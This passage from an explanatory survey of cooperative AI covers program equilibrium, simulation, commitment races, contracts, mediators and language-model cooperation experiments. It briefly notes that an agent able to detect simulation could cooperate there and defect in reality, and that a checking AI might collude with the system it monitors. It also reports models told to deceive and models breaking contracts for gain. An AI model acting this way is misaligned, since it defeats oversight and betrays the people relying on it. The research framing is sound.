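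The players also have to coordinate on the exact text of a program. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld points out that a single extra space in one program would make both programs defect. They would also defect if one said "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other said the equivalent "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand might agree on a text, but this is much harder for two companies that write complicated software at different times. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention AI systems that manage different charitable funds, each with code specific to its own causes.

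Looser tests of the other program's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls a programming tournament from around 2014 in which many entries looked for particular words in the other program's code. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

A more robust program would base its choice on what the other program does, however that program is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four others, describes FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. According to LaVictoire, one of the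 six who wrote the paper, it came out of an April 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from AI.

It's less obvious that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. Each has to prove that the other will cooperate, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about it. Both searches succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S.

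Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of S, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The proof system can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof of S and cooperates.

No real computer can search through every possible proof. Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

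One surprising outcome in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) is that two copies of a program defect against each other even though each cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. The program seems friendlier than FairBot, which defects by default but cooperates with its copy. If there is a proof that both copies defect, each copy finds it and defects, so it is true that both defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that there is such a proof, and both copies defect.

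Critch and colleagues list ten open problems and argue that game theory is poorly equipped for this subject, since researchers still find it hard to predict even a single encounter between two short programs. Duclaux and colleagues have since worked out what happens when the two kinds of program play each other. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which seems wise because intuition is so unreliable in this subject.

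### Running the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that doesn't need proofs. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action. This resembles tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then does whatever the other player did in the previous round.

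When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. This would never end without *e*, which gives every simulation some chance of cooperating outright. Eventually one does, so the chain stops, and each program in it copies that cooperation.

Suppose that the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability *x*. The copying program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*x*. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who cooperates with probability *x* against someone who cooperates with probability *y* averages 1 + 3*y* − *x*. Substituting the first expression for *y* gives the other player an average of

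1 + 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*x*.

This increases with *x* as long as *e* is below 2/3, so the other player does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 3. If *e* is 0.01, a program that always defects gets only 1.03. The penalty is also proportional to how often a program defects. A program that cooperates 95% of the time still gets about 2.9, whereas under the copy test it would be punished as harshly as one that always defects.

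A low *e* makes defection less attractive but requires more computing. When two copies meet, the chain averages 1/*e* runs, or 100 if *e* is 0.01. Raising *e* to 0.5 shortens it to two runs, but then a constant defector gets 2.5 points, only half a point less than a cooperator.

A game with three players is harder because a program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2*e* new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. When *e* is 0.01, the number of simulations nearly doubles at each level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers, so that they stop simulating at the same depth.

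Developers don't all have to choose the same method. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs based on simulation and programs based on proofs can cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is an advance on the copy test, although researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition of "robust". When Oesterheld and his colleagues presented their work at a conference, one game theorist found the lack of a definition strange.

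Proofs and simulations don't settle disagreements about fairness. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two programs could read each other's code perfectly and still be committed to different composers.

### Paying to look, and disarming in steps

In a program game, players can read each other's code without losing any payoff. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another.

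A small example shows why this can help. Suppose a customer is deciding whether to give an AI agent a job. If the customer refuses, both get 0. If the agent does the job honestly, each gets 1. If it cheats, it gets 2 and the customer loses 1. The agent would cheat, so the customer refuses. Now suppose the customer can pay 0.1 to run an exact copy of the agent and see what it will do. In one equilibrium, the customer checks the agent this way half the time and otherwise hires it without checking, and the agent cheats one time in ten. The customer averages 0.8 and the agent averages 1, so both do better. Some cheating remains because a customer who expected none would stop checking.

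Kovařík and his colleagues found that simulation can help both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the player who might be simulated. In other games, it can make both worse off. For instance, an agent that has to keep its lowest acceptable price secret may refuse to deal with anyone who can simulate it.

Players who can't commit to a whole program may be able to give up dangerous options one at a time. Yuan Deng and Conitzer studied this kind of *disarmament* in 2017 and 2018. The players take turns giving up strategies, and each checks that the other has taken its step before taking the next. As Conitzer and Oesterheld explain, a country doesn't want to scrap most of its warheads before its rival has done anything.

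Determining whether a game allows successful disarmament is computationally hard in general. But a folk theorem holds if players can also rule out certain ways of randomising, such as defecting more than 80% of the time. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this approach suits AI, because developers could take turns committing to lines of code that prevent an agent from using those strategies.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose Row limits its chance of defecting to *r* and Column limits its own to *s*. Each defects as often as its limit allows, so Row averages 3 + *r* − 3*s*. Row's average falls by 0.1 when Row lowers its limit by 0.1, but rises by 0.3 when Column does the same. If both know which step is the last, neither has a reason to take it, so neither has a reason to take the step before it, and so on back to the first, as in the game with a hundred rounds. But suppose they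 keep halving their limits in turn, with no last step, and each stops for good if the other does. A player who stops when its own limit is 0.5 and the other's is 0.25 gets 3 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 2.75, whereas if both continue, their averages approach 3.

### Agents that resemble each other

An agent that can't inspect another may still know that the two are similar. People rarely face anyone who thinks exactly as they do, but developers routinely copy software, and two people could easily send copies of the same AI model to negotiate with each other.

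Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes there is a probability *m* that the other will make the same choice. It can expect 3*m* points if it cooperates and 4 − 3*m* if it defects, so it expects more from cooperating when *m* is above two thirds. *Evidential* decision theory recommends choosing this way. Under *causal* decision theory, the agent counts only what its choice brings about. Its cooperation doesn't cause the other's, and defecting gets one point more whatever the other does, so it should defect. Philosophers have argued about this conflict since Robert Nozick wrote about it in 1969, and Conitzer and Oesterheld complain that the debate gives little guidance on how to build an agent that follows either theory.

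In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld and four colleagues avoid the philosophical dispute by letting programs respond to similarity directly. As Duclaux and colleagues describe it, each program receives a single number measuring how similar the two programs are and uses it to choose an action, possibly with some randomness.

The measure doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose a program cooperates whenever the other looks like a copy, always recognizes a true copy, and detects a program that always defects with probability *q*. A player who submits the defecting program averages 4 − 3*q*. If *q* is above one third, this is less than the 3 the player would get by submitting a copy. But the measure has to pick up the differences that affect play. If someone copies a model and changes only what it does in this game, the two models may look almost identical.

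Duclaux and colleagues extend the idea to other kinds of partial information, such as knowing only which company made an agent. In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and also led to more cooperation when successful programs gradually replaced unsuccessful ones in a population. Their aim is partly to prevent cooperation, since an AI system that developers use to check another might collude with it.

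Much of this theory is older than cooperative AI as a field. The copy test, both folk theorems, the proof-based and simulation-based programs, and the work on disarmament all date from before 2020. Simulation-based programs for more than two players came later, as did the results on costly simulation and similarity scores.

### Threats, races and mistakes

Binding commitments also make extortion easier. Suppose Row can publish a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma before Column has written one. Row's program cooperates half the time if Column's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. Column gets 1.5 on average by giving in and at most 1 by refusing, so it gives in, and Row gets 3.5 on average.

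Commitments can strengthen criminals' promises as well as their threats. The 2025 risk report gives the example of ransomware, in which a hacker locks someone's files and demands money. Victims have more reason to pay if the hacker can commit to restoring the files.

In Chicken, being able to read code can even be a disadvantage. Suppose one driver publishes a program that always goes straight. If the other driver's program reads it and chooses the best response, it swerves and gets 0.5. A program that couldn't read code would have been harder to exploit, because it couldn't swerve in response to the first driver's commitment. The second driver could have deterred that commitment with a program that goes straight against anyone who refuses to toss a coin, but only if the first driver knew about it in time. So each side has a reason to commit before the other does, and perhaps before it has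 thought carefully. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, called this a "commitment race" in 2019.

This danger worries me most because it doesn't require malice or misalignment, as with the two drivers who both locked their steering wheels. Better AI could make it worse if it makes commitments quicker to arrange without giving anyone more time to consider them.

A commitment can also be a mistake from the start, or become one when circumstances change. The risk report's main example is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. It was meant to deter an attack, and it was largely irrevocable once triggered. Even a small error rate matters in such a system. If the chance of a false launch were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in thirty years would be about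 26%.

Keeping a person in charge isn't always enough. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

Safety and credibility also conflict. If a leader can cancel a retaliatory strike, an enemy may gamble that the leader will do so. This gives governments a reason to remove people from the decision where a mistake would be worst. The risk report recommends deciding in advance which kinds of commitments AI systems may make and where, and looking for ways to let those systems renegotiate fairly when circumstances change.

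### Reading neural networks

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long. A large neural network is also a program, but its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are very hard for people or other programs to interpret. A program like FairBot would probably fail to prove anything useful about such a network, so it would defect.

Simulation is more promising, because a program can run a network without understanding it. Cooper and colleagues mention this as an advantage of Oesterheld's program. But a company would have to let its rivals run its model, and the rivals would have to know that the copy they received was the one in use. The simulated agent would also have to behave as it would in reality, which is guaranteed in theory because it receives the same input either way. In practice, an agent that handles a company's contracts may have months of emails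 to refer to, and a rival would have to reproduce these convincingly. If the agent can tell that it's in a simulation, it can cooperate there and defect in reality.

Oesterheld suggests in the interview with Filan that a charity could publish the code of the AI system that manages its donations. This is plausible for a charity, which benefits from openness, but less so for a company whose model is its main asset. According to the 2025 risk report, this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet.

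A language model can avoid part of the problem by writing a short program to act for it, because the other side then has to read only the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can do this.

The researchers first gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Some models needed to reason step by step to do well. Mistral Small, which anyone can download, went from 40% to 80% on the original programs when it did so.

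These scores show that models from 2025 could follow unfamiliar code fairly well, and newer ones are probably better. But an agent that misjudged one program in eight would be taking a large risk in a high-stakes negotiation. The agent would also face a harder question than the models did. They had to judge whether a program would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, while the agent would need to know whether the program would cooperate with the agent itself.

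Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match the copies could read the program their opponent had used in the last one. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

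The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not do much better than them. The agents with cooperative instructions lost a moderate amount to the other two kinds. When the researchers modelled how a population of agents would evolve, the plain payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents.

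The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, but the agents themselves kept paying attention to it. Another language model, acting as a judge, found that only about 10% of programs written after the first match showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat.

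This is weak evidence for program equilibrium in particular. Each match had ten rounds, so programs could reward and punish each other without reading any code, as tit-for-tat does. The agents had probably also seen such strategies in their training data. A single-round Prisoner's Dilemma would be a better test, because cooperation would have to depend on the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not converge on cooperation.

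### Learning when to commit

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes agents that can make binding commitments without needing to read each other's code. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. The agents see all the proposals and then decide whether to commit. If they all commit, each must carry out its proposed action; otherwise, each acts freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can safely propose to cooperate, because it isn't bound unless the other side accepts the same plan. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, although mutual defection remains one. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents to maximise their own payoffs while accounting for how their proposals would affect the others' willingness to commit. The agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to defect when no agreement was in force. They also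 learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while the other defected, so an opponent that always proposed this couldn't exploit them.

Another experiment used a game in which one agent could give up 1 point so that the other would gain 2. No single-round plan helped both agents, but agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, and each gained an average of half a point per round. By the usual definition this game has mixed motives, since both agents gain from taking turns, although the researchers call it "purely conflicting". In a further test, up to ten agents chose whether to contribute to a shared fund, and they agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time.

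For the shared fund, the researchers helped the agents by penalising, during training, any proposal that would leave someone worse off than acting independently. This steered the agents towards deals that everyone could accept. The games were also small, and the simulated environment enforced every agreement automatically. Agents that belong to different companies would need some outside system to enforce their agreements.

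## Mechanism design and institutions for AI agents

Someone who can enforce an agreement between two agents can also change the game they play. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to set the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a mechanism designer looks for fines, payments or procedures that would make cooperating each player's best move.

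Designers usually want their rules to meet two conditions. Rules are *incentive compatible* if players do best by being honest about what they want and know. They satisfy *voluntary participation* if every player expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. An auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid meets both conditions. Suppose an AI agent is bidding for an hour of supercomputer time worth £100 to its company. If the best rival bid is £80, the agent wins with an honest bid of £100 and pays £80, just as it would if it bid £90. If the best rival bid is £110, the agent could win only by paying £110 for something worth £100.

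For some problems no such rules exist. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an item. They proved that if either might value it more, no rules can ensure a trade whenever the buyer values it more, unless the rules break one of the two conditions or an outsider puts in money. If each value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, even the best rules let them trade only when the buyer's value is at least £25 higher than the seller's, which wastes about 16% of the possible gains.

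The territorial dispute described earlier, in which B doesn't know whether A is strong, has the same problem. Suppose a peacemaker wants rules that always prevent war. A's share can't depend on what A says about its strength, and it must be at least 0.7, or a strong A would refuse. That leaves B with at most 0.3. But B expects 0.1 from fighting a strong A and 0.5 from fighting a weak one, which averages 0.38, so B refuses. Unless A can prove its strength, peace is certain only if someone else contributes at least 0.08.

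### Changing the game

In *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, a talk at the 2020 NeurIPS workshop, Fearon distinguished playing a game well from designing one. He thought it was fairly clear how AI could help players reach a good outcome in a given game, but less clear how it could help write the rules, and he asked whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design". Dafoe and colleagues credit him with the conjecture that changing the game is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

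A good rule may matter more than a good move in a single encounter, because the rule can improve thousands of encounters. It may also be harder to find, because the people who have to agree on the rules often want different ones. For example, the developers who had to choose how stubborn to make their agents wanted different rules. Both claims are plausible but would be difficult to test.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people could decide what an institution should achieve and leave an AI system to design it. Researchers have already used machine learning to design auctions. Rules designed by an AI system might work better than rules written by people, but be much harder to explain. Dafoe and colleagues think this could matter a great deal in elections, for example, where voters may value a simple system partly because they can see how it works.

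### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a small game, changing the rules can be easy. Suppose the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can sign a contract under which anyone who defects alone pays 1.5 to the player who cooperated. The lone defector's payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, and the lone cooperator's rises from 0 to 1.5:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
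| **Row defects** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row now gets 3 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating is now the dominant strategy, although both players can still defect. Any payment above 1 would have had the same effect. Both players sign because they each expect 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

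It matters that the contract takes effect only if both players accept all of it. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), by Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, warns that payments may work less well when each player can write its own. Suppose each player separately promises the other 1.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 3. But Row can cut its promise to 1.1. Column still cooperates, because 1.1 is more than the 1 it would gain by defecting, so Row gets 3.4 and Column gets 2.6. Column has the same reason to cut its promise.

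Somebody also has to notice a breach and collect the fine. If an observer catches only some defectors, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed 1. A fine of 1.5 is enough only if the observer catches more than two-thirds of them. If the observer catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10, and a player whose payoffs never exceed 4 may be unable to pay it.

### Contracts between learning agents

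*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applies the same fine of 1.5 to a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs, then extends the idea to longer games. In one of these, Cleanup, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if someone removes waste from a nearby river. Removing waste earns nothing, so selfish agents leave the river dirty. Under a contract, the others give the cleaner points for each piece of waste it removes.

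In another game, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 points for each moment of delay, while a car loses only 1. If a car loses three moments by making way and saves the ambulance one, the group gains 97 points but the car loses 3. The ambulance can solve this by giving the car slightly more than 3 points. Without that transfer, the car would never agree to make way.

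Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when one agent proposes a contract and each of the others can veto it, the agents' total reward is as high as possible in every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats. They assume that every agent can see everything relevant, that a contract can attach a payment to any event, and that no agent can refuse to pay.

In these equilibria the proposer takes the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Row could add a signing fee of 2 to the contract. Column would then get 1, the same as without a contract, and Row would get 5. Limiting the payments would be fairer but could lower the total payoff. Letting several agents make proposals isn't a simple remedy either, because the result no longer holds.

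In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts produced the highest possible total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, a standard training method did much worse, probably because the agents had to choose contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues then trained the agents under random contracts before letting them choose. With this change, the agents did at least as well as a single program controlling all of them in nearly all of the complex games.

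The researchers decided in advance what each contract would pay for, and the agents settled only the amount. In Cleanup, for example, the researchers already knew that the group needed a cleaner. For two companies with a new kind of dispute, working out what the contract should pay for could easily be the hardest part.

### Mediators

A *mediator* is a third party that players can allow to act for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than acting alone. If Column delegates, Row gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting alone. If Column doesn't, the mediator defects for Row, which is what Row would have done anyway.

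In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator and the players together, so the mediator had to learn this policy. Without the mediator, the players cooperated less than 1% of the time. With it, each player delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator almost always cooperated when both delegated.

Larger groups are harder because of free riders. Suppose three agents each have 1 unit, which they can keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. Suppose a mediator contributes for its members whenever at least two agents have joined. The third agent does better by staying out, because it then gains 4/3. Ivanov and colleagues therefore have the mediator contribute only 75% of the time when just two agents have joined. An agent that stays out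 then gains 1 on average, the same as if it joined.

One mediator was trained only to maximise its members' total payoff, while a second also had to make joining worthwhile. On a scale from 0 (no cooperation) to 1 (full cooperation), groups of ten agents scored 0.005 with the first mediator and 0.827 with the second. In a version with several rounds and three agents, having agents join for ten rounds at a time raised the score from 0.478 to 0.986, even though they could no longer leave after each round.

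Discouraging free riders in this way hurts the mediator's own members, whose average gain falls from 1/3 to 1/4 when the third agent stays out anyway. The mediator in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) avoids such punishments by looking only for changes that leave none of its members worse off. Both kinds of mediator must be benevolent, and the players have to be sure of that before they hand over control.

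### Paying agents while they learn

A promise of money can sometimes change behaviour at almost no cost. If an outsider promises 1.3 to anyone in the Stag Hunt who hunts the stag alone, that hunter gets 0.1 instead of −1.2. This beats the 0 from hunting a hare, so hunting the stag is better whatever the other player does. Both players then hunt the stag, and because neither hunts alone, the outsider pays nothing.

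*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) applies this idea to programs that are still learning. A *no-regret* learner does about as well in the long run as if it had always used its best single action. Such programs still try bad actions now and then, so the outsider must pay something, but the average payment per round shrinks towards zero. The method works because the target is already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an outsider would have to keep paying each player at least 1 every round.

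Players can also pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) gives conditions under which a player can profit by paying the other players' programs to learn a different outcome. Allowing payments between agents may therefore benefit whoever best understands the learning process.

### An auction for each word

Online, the most commercially important use of mechanism design is in the auctions that decide which advertisements people see. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) adapts such auctions to text that several advertisers want to influence. In the paper's example, a fictional airline and Hawaiian resort could share one advertisement for a flight and a stay.

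A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a *token*, a word or part of one, according to a list of probabilities. Each advertiser submits its own model and a bid, and the auction averages the models' probabilities, weighted by bid. Suppose a resort bids 3 and an airline bids 1. If the resort's model gives the word "Fly" a 20% chance of coming next and the airline's gives it 80%, the combined chance is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%.

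Dütting and colleagues set the price by extending the second-price rule. They base an advertiser's payment on the lowest bid at which it would still have got the token it prefers. Their only assumption about what advertisers want is that an advertiser prefers one set of probabilities to another when the first is clearly closer to that of the advertiser's own model.

Dütting and colleagues tried this with a publicly available model and two advertisers. As the balance of the bids shifted, the text moved smoothly from one advertiser's message to the other's, with a sensible joint advertisement in between. This shows that the averaging can produce readable text, but not that real advertisers would bid honestly. They argue that an advertiser couldn't usefully manipulate single tokens because language models don't plan ahead, but this assumption looks less safe as models improve. *Online Advertisements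 with LLMs* (2023) adds that bidding on every token requires a lot of communication, and proposes bidding on finished text instead. In both designs the reader isn't a player, so rules that suit every advertiser may still produce a misleading advertisement.

### Reputation and identity

Reputation systems need less central control than contracts or auctions. Dafoe and colleagues describe a good reputation as a kind of collateral, which an agent loses if it cheats. Sites such as eBay already use ratings so that strangers can trade.

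For this to work, an agent must not be able to escape its history by changing its name. Suppose agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each time, and everyone cooperates with newcomers. An agent can defect, collect 4, take a new name and repeat. Agents that cooperate get 3, so defecting is worse than cooperating only if taking a new name lowers an agent's payoff by more than 1. The others could refuse to trust newcomers, but honest newcomers would suffer too.

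AI agents are harder to keep track of than people, since a company can copy an agent, replace the model inside it or start a thousand new ones. Standard IDs, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's memo recommends, would help only if each ID could be traced to someone who stays the same, such as the company responsible for the agent.

### Which rules help language models?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare these rules most directly in *CoopEval*. They tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, on four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small Traveler's Dilemma, a game about trusting someone with an investment, and a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund. They told each model to maximise its own points. Without added rules, nearly all the models defected almost every time.

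The researchers then added one rule at a time. For repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. For reputation, players changed partners but could see each partner's recent record. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a mediator or a contract, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

The table below shows how far each rule moved the models' average payoff from universal defection (0%) to universal cooperation (100%). For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users kept switching to models that scored better. They could not run this simulation for reputation, because partners changed every round.

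| Rule | Six models in equal numbers | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' past partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | Nearly 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of rule can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that future rounds are likely enough for the rules that depend on them. So the large differences must come from how well the models used the rules. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium in these dilemmas. For instance, if everyone else refuses a contract, a single player's signing it has no effect.

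Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, and giving the models more history made the results worse. Publishing AI agents' records may therefore not be enough to make them trustworthy, since the agents also have to interpret those records sensibly.

Contracts did best partly because one good proposal was enough. In the shared-fund game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the other players did. Mediation did less well because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate even when delegating was in their interest.

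The gains from contracts were uneven, however. Gemini without step-by-step reasoning averaged 114%, while Claude averaged 56%. In these games, an agent can score above 100% only if another agent gets less than it would under full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Christoffersen and colleagues' result about proposers would also lead us to expect unequal deals.

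The near-perfect scores in the last column are encouraging because competition usually drives cooperators out of a social dilemma, whereas here it drove out the models that handled the rules badly. But users in the simulation could choose only among these six models, none of which had been built to exploit a contract. Each combination of models played only three times. The games also had clear payoffs, and software enforced every agreement.

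### When an agent can break its word

Agents outside such games will often write their contracts in ordinary language. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that an outside authority can't enforce an agreement unless it knows what the parties agreed. It compares contracts that range from ordinary prose to formal terms. A computer can carry out a contract written as code, but the parties have to foresee every case. A prose contract can cover "reasonable delays" without listing them, but someone then has to decide which delays are reasonable.

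*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tests whether language models keep such agreements, and the results are much less encouraging. The models broke contracts when doing so benefited them, although keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. They also negotiated contracts worth less than those of a simple program that gradually made concessions, and left out special cases that ordinary language would have let them cover. Forbidding breaches in the prompt or having the agents interact repeatedly made them more reliable, but often greatly reduced the contracts' value.

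The researchers conclude that contracts between agents will need institutional incentives, because both the agents and the people they work for may otherwise benefit from breaking the contracts. Better-behaved models might help, but a company that gains from its agent's breaches has little reason to choose such a model.

### Rules without a ruler

Most of these rules need an authority that can make a loser pay and a designer who knows roughly what the players want. AI agents that belong to different firms or states may have neither.

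Not knowing the players' preferences is the lesser problem. If Row secretly gains 2 from defecting alone, a fine of 1.5 won't stop it, but a fine of 10 deters anyone who would gain less than 10. When McAleer and colleagues gave their mediator a wrong model of what the agents wanted, the results gradually fell back to what the agents achieved without the mediator, because the agents could always decline its help. Voluntary rules therefore offer some protection against a designer's mistakes, at least for the players.

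However, larger fines make the observer's mistakes more harmful to the players. A player gains 2 by signing the contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose it thinks that the observer will wrongly accuse it 20% of the time and will never wrongly accuse the other player. On average, these mistakes would wipe out the whole gain if the fine were 10, but would reduce it by only 0.3 if the fine were 1.5. A designer who knows less about the players' preferences needs a larger fine, so the players have to trust the observer more.

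Companies in the same country already have an authority, since they can sue each other. Courts are too slow and expensive for thousands of small deals a day, but the agents could each leave a deposit of 1.5 with a payment service before they start. Dafoe and colleagues also mention contracts that software executes automatically, and tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors that could serve as evidence after an accident. These tools work best when a machine can check what happened, which is easy for the arrival of a payment but hard for the honesty of an agent's advice.

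The objection is much stronger for states. No court can make a great power pay a fine, and a rival would probably suspect any mediator of taking sides. If an authority could enforce a contract between two states' AI systems, it could also enforce the promises that would prevent Fearon's preventive wars. Programs that read each other's code could in theory do without an enforcer, but each state would have to open its systems to the other. Repeated play doesn't need an enforcer either, and it did well in Tewolde and colleagues' tests. But the players in those tests always survived to the next round, and a state facing a first strike can't count on that.

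## Collusion and other harmful cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues warned in their 2020 paper that a group that gets better at cooperating can also get better at harming everyone else. Criminals who can check one another's reputations on an anonymous website trade more safely, at their victims' expense. Firms, exam candidates and bidders in an auction can collude when they are supposed to compete. Many cooperative skills also help with *coercion*, or getting something through threats or force. An agent that understands what another party fears can use this knowledge to reassure or blackmail it.

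### Skills with two uses

Researchers who try to make agents cooperative might therefore make them better extortionists and cartel members. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize in response that large gains in cooperative skill, if widely shared, usually leave people better off overall. Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, so only a larger harm to outsiders could outweigh it. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody makes them, much as two chess players who both train hard stay evenly matched. Historically, large cooperative groups also seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

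Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with chess works best for threats that only transfer wealth between parties. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, and they point out that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards each other. That is true so far, but one failure of deterrence could outweigh decades of caution. Large states have also fought far larger wars than tribes could. The hypothesis covers only skills that spread widely, so it is little reassurance if one company has a much better negotiating agent than everyone else.

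Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that researchers look for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Ordinary talk is a good candidate, because an agent can ignore messages if listening doesn't benefit it. Reputation systems and hardware that can verify an observation probably help honest agents more than liars.

Commitment is a harder case because it can support threats as well as promises. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether multilateral commitments, such as contracts, might favour cooperation more than unilateral ones. This distinction mostly works against extortion. A hacker can make a threat alone, but no company would sign a contract that let the hacker lock its files. This only holds if the company is asked before the attack, because it may sign almost anything once its files are locked.

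Requiring consent does much less to prevent collusion. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges a low price, it earns 4 and its rival earns nothing. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the contract that solved that game, under which a lone defector pays the other player 1.5, would also keep petrol prices high. Both stations would sign it, and drivers would pay more. Such a contract is illegal in most countries, but software could enforce it without a court. Protecting drivers would require the consent of everyone the contract affects, including the stations' customers, who could number in the thousands.

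### How programs learn to keep prices high

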